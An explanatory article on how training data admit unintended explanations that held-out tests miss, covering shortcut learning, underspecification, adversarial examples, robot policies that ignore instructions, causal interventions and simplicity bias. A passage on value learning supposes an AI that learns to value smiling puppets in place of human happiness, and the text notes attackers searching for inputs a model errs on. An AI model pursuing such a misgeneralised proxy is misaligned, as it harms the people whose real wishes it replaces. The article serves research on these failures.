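# How unintended explanations of training data cause errors that test sets miss

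## What it means for two explanations to fit the same data

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. This suits tasks that people can do but can't spell out, such as telling a cat from a dog in a photograph. But any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so the program may learn a rule its designer didn't intend. If the learned rule and the intended one give the same answers on everything the designer checks, the difference won't show until the program is given an input on which they disagree.

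The examples form the *training set*. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a label, the output the designer considers correct. A learning algorithm adjusts a *model*, now usually a neural network with millions or more adjustable numbers, until the model's outputs match the labels. An *explanation* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs and fits the training examples. The word refers to the rule a model has learned, not to reasons the model might give for its outputs. The *intended explanation* is the rule the designer wanted. An *unintended explanation* is a different rule that fits the training examples as well, or nearly as well.

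Examples always come from a particular source, such as one hospital's patients or the photographs on one website. That source, with its own mix of cases, is the *training distribution*. Before training, designers normally set aside some examples at random. This *held-out test set* is used to measure how well the model does on inputs it was not trained on. Google's guidance for developers describes the test set as a proxy for real-world data, provided that the training examples, test examples and real-world data are all statistically alike. The random split makes the training and test examples alike, but it does not make either resemble real-world data.

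### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem of sorting pictures that each contain a white star or a white moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always at the top left or bottom right. So at least three rules sort the training set without an error: go by shape, count the white pixels and answer "star" when there are many, or go by position alone.

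The held-out pictures come from the same source and have the same regularities, so all three rules get them all right too. To tell the rules apart, someone has to construct a picture that the training distribution never produces.

| Picture | By shape | By pixel count | By position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary star, top right | star | star | star |
| Ordinary moon, top left | moon | moon | moon |
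| Ordinary star, top left | star | star | moon |
| Enlarged moon, top left | moon | star | moon |

The bottom two pictures are *distinguishing inputs*, meaning that the intended explanation and an unintended one give different outputs on them. One picture can't separate all three rules because there are only two possible answers, but the two pictures together can. A model that goes by shape answers "star" and then "moon", one that counts pixels answers "star" both times, and one that goes by position answers "moon" both times.

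Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network on the problem, and it learned to tell the shapes apart by position. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing on pictures where each shape appeared equally often in every corner, because a rule based on position is then right only half the time. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of the picture, could not have learned this rule. Which rule a model learns therefore depends on its design as well as on the examples. It also depends on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of a learning algorithm to prefer simpler rules among those that fit. An unintended explanation that is easier to learn than the intended one is called a *shortcut*.

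A star might appear at the top left by accident, because a new illustrator joined the project. Somebody who had worked out that the network goes by position might also draw one there to fool it. In that case the picture is an *adversarial input*, which is an input that a person or a search process chose because the model errs on it. Accidents may be rare, but somebody looking for errors can supply the same picture as often as they like.

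Let f be the intended rule, g another rule, and x₁, …, xₙ the training inputs. Both rules fit the training data if g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) for every i, and a distinguishing input is any x with g(x) ≠ f(x). Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use essentially this definition in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, and point out that a learner that has only the observations cannot tell such a g from f.

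The number of candidates for g is enormous. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, counted them for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images and 2^N ways of sorting them into two groups. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining ways. After n different labelled images, 2^(N − n) are left, and n is negligible compared with N for any training set that anyone could collect. Nearly all of the remaining ways sort unseen images arbitrarily and would fail the first test on new images. The few that cause trouble, like position, stay correct as long as the inputs come from the same source.

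### The ambiguity nobody considered

In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a designer who trains a system for a month and then releases a fixed version of it. If the real inputs differ from the training data, the system may make repeated errors, because the data "may fail to pin down some key ambiguity that we didn't consider". Adding some stars at the top left would resolve the ambiguity between shape and position, but a designer who hadn't thought of that ambiguity would have no reason to add them to the training data or to test for them.

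Yudkowsky's essay criticised Bill Hibbard's proposal to train a program to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to base a more powerful machine's values on that recognition. Yudkowsky objected that labelled photographs of smiles leave open whether a molecule-sized model of a smiling face counts as a smile, and that nobody would think to include one. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) calls such cases "unforeseen inductions". If the examples rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly, a machine might learn to value human-shaped things that proclaim happiness, and build animatronic puppets.

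Christiano also argued that an ambiguity can last a long time even if the system keeps learning. Suppose a trainer asks a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the trainer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the first answer if all three are consistent. The trainer then picks one of the halves, splits it again, and continues down to a single number, which a person checks by hand. If the system's only mistake is that it counts 1 as a prime, every answer about a range that starts at 1 is wrong, but these answers are all consistent with one another. The rules "no divisors except 1 and itself" and "exactly two divisors" agree on every whole number above 1, so only the number 1 can distinguish them. The hand check lands on 1 once in 8,000 runs, so Christiano puts the expected number of errors before the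 system corrects the mistake at about 8,000.

Later work described the same problem in different terms. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) called it "inductive ambiguity identification" and posed the research problem of building a system that detects when its training data leave a case undecided and then asks a person. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as a mismatch between what the designer really wants and the proxy that the system learns from. Under this definition, the proxy includes the choice of data as well as the scoring formula, so a flawless scoring formula alone does not remove the mismatch.

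### When the learned rule steers an action

A program that misfiles a picture of a star does little harm, but the same mismatch does more when the program controls a machine. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to put a cup on a left or right target, following text instructions worded like speech. In the demonstrations for "left", the cup was purple and a blue towel lay in the background. For "right", the cup was green and the table bare. One of the models they tried succeeded in every trial with these familiar pairings. When they crossed the pairings, so that each instruction came with the other's scene, it failed every trial. Each time, it reached with the arm that matched the cup and towel, and it carried on with the wrong task without stopping or fumbling. This was a single training run with twenty trials for each arrangement,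 so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the pattern leaves little doubt that this model had learned to choose an arm from the scene rather than the instruction.

A model's actions also change the inputs it receives later, whereas in a filing task the inputs are the same whatever the model does. Taylor and colleagues point out that the data a system receives in use can depend on its own behaviour, as when spammers rewrite their messages in response to a spam filter. A rule that held in the training distribution can therefore stop holding because someone deployed a model that relied on it.

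Test accuracy is an average, and for many uses an average is what counts. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Where such events are possible, one input on which the rules disagree can matter more than a million on which they agree. Soares thought mistakes of this kind in learned values would be "both dangerous and difficult to notice".

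### Overfitting, wrong labels and lack of ability

Test sets exist to catch *overfitting*, which happens when a model fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to fresh examples from the same source. A model can pass this test and still have learned the wrong thing, as in an old story about tanks that Yudkowsky retells with a warning that it may not be true. Researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train a network on half of each. The network classifies the other 100 photographs correctly, so it has not simply memorised its training examples. But on the Pentagon's own photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers had taken the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

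Versions of the story differ (in the one Taylor and colleagues give, the network sorts Soviet tanks from American ones), which is a reason to treat it as a parable. They also report a similar first-hand account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bug on different days, and a classifier sorted the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

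Memorising and learning an unintended rule can overlap. Yang and colleagues consider the task of recognising strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training set is all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a model can store those two and reject everything else. This model has only memorised the answers, yet it passes any test drawn from strings of up to four symbols and fails on 000111. A test set drawn from the training distribution can reveal memorising only if that distribution contains something the model has not memorised.

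Wrong labels are a different problem. If someone has labelled some moons as stars, the intended rule no longer fits the training set, and the fix is to correct the labels. In the stars-and-moons problem, every label is already correct. Relabelling the data more carefully would produce the same training set, and the network would learn position again, so fixing the problem requires new inputs.

An error caused by an unintended rule is most likely to be mistaken for a lack of ability, because a wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) separated these causes by asking three AI models from 2025 to state the rule behind each puzzle as well as solve it. Each of the 480 puzzles shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer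 the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers judged by hand whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or one that did not fit. The stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, so it was decent evidence of the rule the model had used.

The intended rule in one puzzle was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead gave a rule that sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the code number of their colour, and removed the first two. The code numbers were an arbitrary convention for turning the pictures into text. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the new grid, which was in effect a distinguishing input. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right across the whole set when the puzzles were in text form, slightly more than the 73% people got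 from pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids were based on unintended or ill-fitting rules, compared with about 7% for people (roughly a fifth of the people's rules were too unclear to classify).

When the same models received the puzzles as images, the opposite fault appeared. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Here the model lacked ability, because it had the right rule and could not carry it out. More skill would fix this but might not fix the other fault, since a model can be excellent at applying the wrong rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of house cats and dogs. It may sort such pictures better than any human and still have no way to infer that wild cats are cats. *Alignment via Generalization* further argues that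 more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the proxy and the real objective.

### Intended by whom

The training pictures don't determine whether shape or position is the right answer. If a printer had wanted to sort the pictures by which corners need ink, a network that learned position would succeed, and one that learned shape would fail as soon as a star appeared at the top left. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations about it. Yudkowsky wrote that which classification is correct depends on your preferences, not on the data. Beger and colleagues likewise decline to call the unintended rules in their puzzles incorrect.

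Researchers have not agreed on how to define the fault without referring to what someone intended. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists several competing definitions of a shortcut feature, including a feature that fails when the distribution changes, one that has no causal link to the label, and one that a small disturbance easily disrupts. These definitions don't always cover the same features. A cue can have no causal link to the label and still be reliable everywhere the model will be used, in which case the model's owner may have no reason to object to it.

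The same problem arises in animal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by detecting fine differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish colours disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odour. Smell had been enough to solve the maze, although the experimenters had meant the task to depend on colour.

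## Why a perfect test score leaves the choice open

A held-out test measures how often a model errs on inputs from one source. When a model gets every test input right, its designer can conclude that errors are rare on inputs from that source and work out how rare. But this conclusion is about an average, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any particular input or show which rule the model has learned.

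### What the score guarantees

Suppose the model has learned an unintended rule, and let p be the probability that an input drawn at random from the training distribution is a distinguishing input. Each test input gets the same answer from both rules with probability 1 − p. If the designer draws n test inputs independently, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that the test contains no distinguishing input at all is

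(1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small.

The table shows this calculation for a test of 10,000 inputs. The last column gives the number of errors to expect once people start using the model.

| p | Chance of a perfect score on 10,000 inputs | Expected errors in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 5% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 90% | 10 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

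If the right and wrong rules give different answers on only 0.001% of inputs (p = 0.00001), a model that has learned the wrong rule will still get a perfect score on a 10,000-input test about nine times out of ten. When the test does include one such input, the model gets 9,999 answers right, and the designer may well blame the one error on a wrong label.

In practice, the designer knows the score and has to infer p from it. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which is 0.03% for 10,000 inputs. If p were higher, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time, so a designer who sees one can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.03%. Lowering that limit to 0.001% would take about 300,000 test inputs without an error.

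This is the simplest case of a bound from a 2005 tutorial by Langford, which *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) sets out in full. For any number of test errors, the bound is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still be reasonably likely. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives a cruder bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most the test error plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of test inputs. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.4 percentage points, so for a perfect score this bound is about 45 times looser than the first. Both bounds hold for any model, whatever rule it uses, but they require that the test inputs played no part in training the model and that later inputs come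 from the same distribution.

Even then, a test can be too small compared with the number of inputs the model handles afterwards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets for language models contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while the models answer billions a day. If the probability p that an input is a distinguishing one is 0.00001, the chance of at least one among a million inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000, or 99.995%.

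Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that got a harmless answer in the test might get a harmful one on another try. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test query and found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of queries, which let them extrapolate to larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method can forecast risk for a hundred or more times as many queries as were tested, but it assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries.

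### When somebody chooses the input

An attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. The model errs on every distinguishing input by definition, so an attacker who submits only those inputs gets an error rate of 100%, however small p is. Finding one by random sampling takes 1/p tries on average, which is slow when p is small, but a search that uses the model's responses can be much faster.

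*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are points on two 500-dimensional spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The model has to tell which sphere a point is on, so the intended rule is to measure the distance from the centre. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no errors. They then moved correctly classified points along the sphere in small steps, each time in the direction that made the network's answer worse, and found points that the network misclassified. These points still lay exactly on the sphere, so the test could in principle have drawn them.

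A simpler network from the same experiments shows how a wrong rule can make almost no errors. It squares 500 coordinates of the point, multiplies each square by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. The rule is right for every point only if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million examples, 325 weights were outside that range. The high and low weights average out on a random point, and the estimated error rate was about 10^−20. At that rate, testing a billion random points a second would turn up an error about once every 3,000 years. But anyone who knows the weights can construct an error immediately by placing a point on the axis of a coordinate whose weight is outside the range.

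Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network from weights that were all correct and kept training it. Its average loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce) on test data kept falling, but its loss on the worst inputs rose steeply. After 1,000 steps, the search could find errors again.

### When the source contains no distinguishing inputs

If p is exactly 0, then (1 − p)^n is 1 for every n, so no test from that source can catch the wrong rule, and no further training data from it can correct the rule. This was the case with the stars and moons, because a star never appeared at the top left. The designer then needs a different source, whereas if p is small but positive, they can keep sampling from the same one until a distinguishing input appears.

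*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) relates this to what statisticians call a lack of positivity, meaning that some relevant combination of circumstances has no chance of appearing in the data. The paper illustrates the problem with a standard epidemic model. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts are therefore enough to estimate this difference, but not β or D individually.

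If case counts grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, they fit a disease with a transmission rate β of 1.2 and an infectious period D of 1 day, but also one with β = 0.25 and D = 20. Under the model, about 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first disease and about 48% at the peak of the second. Counting cases every hour instead of every day would measure the growth rate more precisely but wouldn't help choose between the two. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by computer, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of D from which the program started its search. Determining which disease is the right one would take a different kind of data, namely observations of how long patients stay infectious.

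In such cases the intended rule ties with its rivals on the test, but in others it can score lower. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink. The ink reflects a doctor's judgment, which may rest on things the photograph does not show. A model that uses the ink can therefore score higher than one that uses only the lesion, and a designer who picks the model with the best test score would then pick the wrong one.

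### Fifty models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. To find out how common this is, they repeated a procedure several times, changing almost nothing except the random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as a network's starting values. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them *stress tests*, sets of inputs that each probe one particular weakness.

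One group consisted of 50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely helped predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

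The researchers also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy. For the stress test, the researchers used sentences that mention a person by profession and whose wording settles whom the pronoun refers to. They measured how closely each model's preferences followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on the stereotype much more than others, and it was hard to tell which ones from their accuracy scores.

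A third group of 15 models predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, again with similar test scores. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed laboratory tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. In two models that differed only in their random seed, these changes altered decisions mostly for different patients. A model trained without any time stamps scored just as well on the ordinary test, so the models had not needed the time of day to do well on it.

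The evidence from skin photographs is weaker than the rest. The researchers compared accuracy within four groups of skin type, and the variation between seeds was hard to attribute to chance in only one group. Comparing seeds also reveals only what training leaves to chance. If every seed leads to the same unintended rule, the models will make the same errors, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. On the pixelated pictures, the fall in accuracy that all 50 models shared, from 75.9% to 19.7%, was much larger than the differences between them. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates the problem.

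In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately looked for alternative rules by training several models together and penalising any two that were sensitive to the same changes in the input. On a task that involved answering questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture.

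If researchers train many models and keep the one that does best on a stress test, the winner may just have been lucky. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared models trained from different random seeds by how often a verifier could prove that no small change to an image would alter the model's answer. On handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but on a dataset called Mars Frost the correlation was as low as 31.1%. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before claiming that one model beats another, because two runs of the same model can differ significantly.

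### Robots that succeed without following the instruction

Comparing models trained with different random seeds can show that a choice was open, but finding out which rule a model has learned requires inputs on which the rules give different outputs. In the experiment with the cup and the towel, Gerigk and colleagues built such inputs by swapping the scenes that went with the two instructions. An ordinary test pairs instructions with scenes as in training, so p is 0 for the rules "follow the instruction" and "follow the cue". On the swapped pairs, the researchers count how often the robot carries out the instruction. They separately count how often it attempts the task that matches the cue, because a robot that fails to carry out the instruction has not necessarily followed the cue.

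The real-world result came from a single training run, but Gerigk and colleagues also did simulations with three runs for each model. In one simulation, a robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or its right. The background in the 400 demonstrations was always brown for "left" and white for "right". The table gives average results for four of the models.

| Model | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Followed the background, crossed pairs |
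|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% |

The first column of scores does not predict the last. SmolVLA had the highest score on familiar pairs and never followed the background, though it failed nearly every crossed trial. π0.5 scored almost as well on familiar pairs but followed the background every time. All the models learned from the same demonstrations, so the differences come from the models themselves and are relevant to how training settles on one rule.

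Gerigk and colleagues planted these cues, and each experiment had only two tasks, so we can't tell from the results how often the same thing happens when nobody plants a cue. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot models on LIBERO-Object, a standard benchmark in which each scene comes with one instruction although several objects are within reach. All four models succeeded in at least 98% of trials with the original instructions. When the researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model, and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On physical robots, two of the models, given a new instruction, completed the old task in 74.2% and 90.8% of trials and the new one in 5.8% and 3.3%.

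The instruction had some effect on what the robots did, but it rarely determined which object they picked up. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success on the same benchmark fell to between 49% and 87%. A simple classifier could also identify the requested object from the models' internal activity.

An easier way to check a benchmark is to leave out the instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. With a gap of only about three points, a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a robot follows instructions. Changing the instruction or the scene can also expose errors that look absurd. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to pick up the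 salad dressing with "xxx", and the robot still picked it up. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

### What more data can settle

Robot datasets are small and narrow, and larger, more varied ones could plausibly shrink p until it hardly mattered, though size and variety help in different ways. A rule that disagrees with the intended one on a fraction p of inputs fits n training examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so a larger training set rules out wrong rules with smaller p. In the experiment with the spheres, the simpler network reached a perfect solution with an unlimited supply of fresh examples, but 50 million examples were not enough for the larger network. A larger training set cannot rule out a wrong rule with p = 0.

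Drawing data from a more varied source helps because the data starts to include inputs on which the intended and unintended explanations give different answers. The results of Jiang and colleagues are tentative evidence that this works. In the training data for LIBERO-Goal, a companion benchmark, all the tasks share one layout, so a robot can't infer its task from the scene and needs the instruction. The models relied on the instruction heavily, and replacing it with a random sentence cut their success from about 97% to between 4% and 12%.

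But a model can learn shortcuts even from a dataset that is varied as a whole. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied robot training sets that pool many smaller collections, and traced shortcuts to a combination of little variety within each collection and large differences between collections. Suppose one laboratory films only drawers, always from above, and another films only cups, always from the side. The pooled data contain two tasks and two camera angles, but a model can still identify the task from the angle alone. Adding ten more laboratories, each with its own task and angle, would not change that. It would help if each laboratory filmed both tasks from both angles.

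So the reply holds when the new data break the link between the cue and the task. A designer who knows about the cue can break it directly. One who doesn't can still vary the camera, lighting and background at random in every demonstration, which breaks their links with the task even if nobody suspected them. Against an attacker, this helps only if it removes the distinguishing inputs or makes them too hard to find, because the error rate on those that remain is still 100%.

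### When watching is not enough

Varying a cue at random is an intervention, because someone sets the cue's value instead of recording the value it already has. Several papers from 2026 argue that a learner can't resolve some ambiguities without interventions, however many observations it collects.

The basic case is a hidden common cause. A barometer's needle falls before a storm because low air pressure produces both. Someone who sees only the needle and the weather cannot tell whether the needle causes the storm. Pushing the needle down by hand would show that it doesn't, because no storm would follow. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y after observing X, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability after forcibly setting X. With a hidden common cause and no direct effect, P(Y | X) differs from P(Y), but P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y).

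Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, apply this to AI systems that learn from rewards. They prove that a reward that depends only on X and Y can't rule out a direct effect of X on Y, so a system can go on collecting rewards with the wrong causal model. A system can find the mistake by recording what happens when it sets X itself. The proof assumes that the system can set X independently of whatever normally determines it, and that it gets enough trials. They tested the idea in a simulation and by criticising the written reasoning of language models, but have not yet used it to train a language model.

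*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) calculates how many causal structures can fit the same observations. For example, a set of lamps might always be either all on or all off because one lamp is switched at random and each of the others copies some lamp in the set. Three such lamps have nine possible wirings, which someone who only watches can't tell apart. Switching off each lamp in turn by hand and seeing which others go dark with it reveals the wiring. In a larger construction, with two layers of ten variables and a common source, 2^100 possible wirings (about 10^30) produce identical observations. A learner that only observes can only guess among them, while ten interventions are enough to identify the right one, provided each reveals its full effect.

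Emadi chose these systems because they are extremely ambiguous, and the gap shrinks under milder assumptions. Observations are enough to predict the effect of almost any intervention if every combination of values sometimes occurs, the random influences on different variables are independent, and the learner already has a list of which variables act directly on which. Hidden common causes bring the ambiguity back even when the learner has that list for the visible variables.

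The argument therefore covers fewer cases than p = 0 does. Nobody needs to push the barometer's needle if they can measure the air pressure, and a photograph of a star at the top left is equally useful whether somebody finds it or makes it. Interventions become necessary when the cause stays hidden, or when the cue and the thing it stands for never occur separately without intervention. Observations remain useful alongside interventions. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) finds that, for a class of simple linear models, small changes in the mix of the two kinds of data can have an exponential effect on how fast a learner identifies the causal structure. When the interventions are weak and the noise is moderate, passive observations help by showing how much the system varies by itself.

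A model can also have interventional data and fail to use them. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models on artificial worlds in which Y tends to be low when X is high, even though raising X raises Y. Increasing the share of interventional examples in training from none to all did not make the models better at predicting the direction of the effect. When the prompt contained only passive observations, a model trained entirely on interventional examples got the direction backwards in 29 of 50 worlds and right in 7. A model that saw only the results of interventions on X, both in training and in the prompt, got it right in 41. Another model, trained on prompts that mixed the two kinds of evidence, got it right in 18 worlds and backwards in 19. When Xun deleted the passive observations from that model's prompts without retraining it, the model got the direction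 right in seven of the nine worlds tested.

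## How training settles on one explanation

Training ends with a single model, however many rules fit the data. When several rules fit equally well, something in the learning algorithm must determine which one the model learns, as with the robot models that learned different rules from the same demonstrations. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) divides this selection into two steps. The model's design fixes which rules it can express, and the procedure that adjusts its weights then selects one of those that fit the data.

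For modern networks, the first step, fitting the training data, rules out very little. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a standard set of photographs with random ones. Ordinary networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly, but they did badly on new photographs because there was no pattern to find. With the true labels, the same networks did well on new photographs. Since these networks can express rules that sort images arbitrarily, the tie-break between rules that fit the data must steer training away from arbitrary ones when the labels are real.

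### How gradient descent breaks a tie

Nearly all networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The stars and moons can show how this chooses between explanations that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a very simple model receives two measurements of each picture. The shape measurement s is 1 for a star and −1 for a moon. The position measurement q is 3 in the corners where stars usually appear and −3 in the other corners. Its values are larger because position is more conspicuous in the pixels than shape. The model computes w₁s + w₂q, and the designer wants the result to be 1 for stars and −1 for moons.

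Every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fits the training pictures perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only shape, and (0, 1/3) only position. If both weights start at 0, each step of gradient descent changes w₂ three times as much as w₁, because a change in w₂ has three times the effect on the output. Training therefore ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. If a star appears in a moon's corner, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model classifies it as a moon.

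This pair has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the pairs that fit. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data in any linear model with at least as many measurements as examples. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, because they are not linear. But *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that in neural networks, too, keeping the weights small amounts to a strong preference for rules that a short computer program could carry out.

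### The evidence for simplicity bias

Part of the preference for simple rules exists before training starts. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a network random weights and checked which rule it computed. The rules were Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The probability of a rule fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the rule's length in bits after a standard compression program shortens it. A rule that needs 10 more bits is therefore about 1,000 times rarer. The pattern hardly depended on how the researchers drew the random weights. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that, as a result, someone drawing weights at random might need only a few tries to fit the training set if the intended rule is simple.

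Simplicity bias became a standard explanation of shortcuts through 2020 work by Shah and colleagues. As *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) recounts, they proved that networks favour the simpler of two boundaries between classes, and found that networks relied on a simple feature even when a complex one predicted the labels better. Later researchers described a mechanism called gradient starvation. Once a simple feature accounts for most of the examples, little loss remains, so gradient descent barely changes the weights that would pick up other features. The 2026 paper reports a similar pattern in pictures of textures. The networks learned from a few broad, gradual variations in brightness and ignored fine detail that predicted the labels better, although they could learn the fine detail when no simpler feature was available.

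In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) tracked a standard image classifier as it trained on Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. At intervals, they gave the classifier the whole photograph, the bird alone and the background alone. For landbirds on land, its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

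They also proved that, in an idealised and very wide network, the background dominates early in training if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Here α is the share of training examples in which the background agrees with the label, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the background and the bird as features. If the background agrees in 95% of examples, the condition holds when the background is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. At 75% it has to be more than twice as strong, and at 50% no strength is enough. When the condition holds, the model goes through an early period in which it leans towards the wrong answer on every example with an unusual background. The theorem doesn't establish which feature dominates at the end of training, and Fazla and Hashemi don't strictly define "strength", so nobody can check the condition in advance on new photographs.

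Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem, but *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that nobody planned. Two classifiers of the same type learned to find tumours in prostate tissue, one from ordinary photographs of stained tissue and the other from infrared images of the same tissue, which record its chemistry in ten bands. The infrared model was right on 76.4% of test images and the photograph model on 83.9%. These figures have wide margins of error, but the gap was clearer on AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks tumours above healthy tissue (83.0% for the infrared model and 90.8% for the photograph model).

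The infrared images did contain the information. When the researchers used a network to convert them into imitation stained photographs and trained on those, accuracy rose to 83.2%. The classifier trained on the original infrared images was ignoring their spatial structure. When Oh and colleagues retrained it on images averaged down to a single colour, its test accuracy fell by less than 0.5 percentage points, while the model for stained tissue lost more than 20. Average infrared colour is a fairly good guide to tumours, so a classifier can rely on it as a shortcut. Oh and colleagues attribute the problem to simplicity bias, and their tests fit that explanation. They also note that the infrared model would have seemed acceptable without another model to compare it with.

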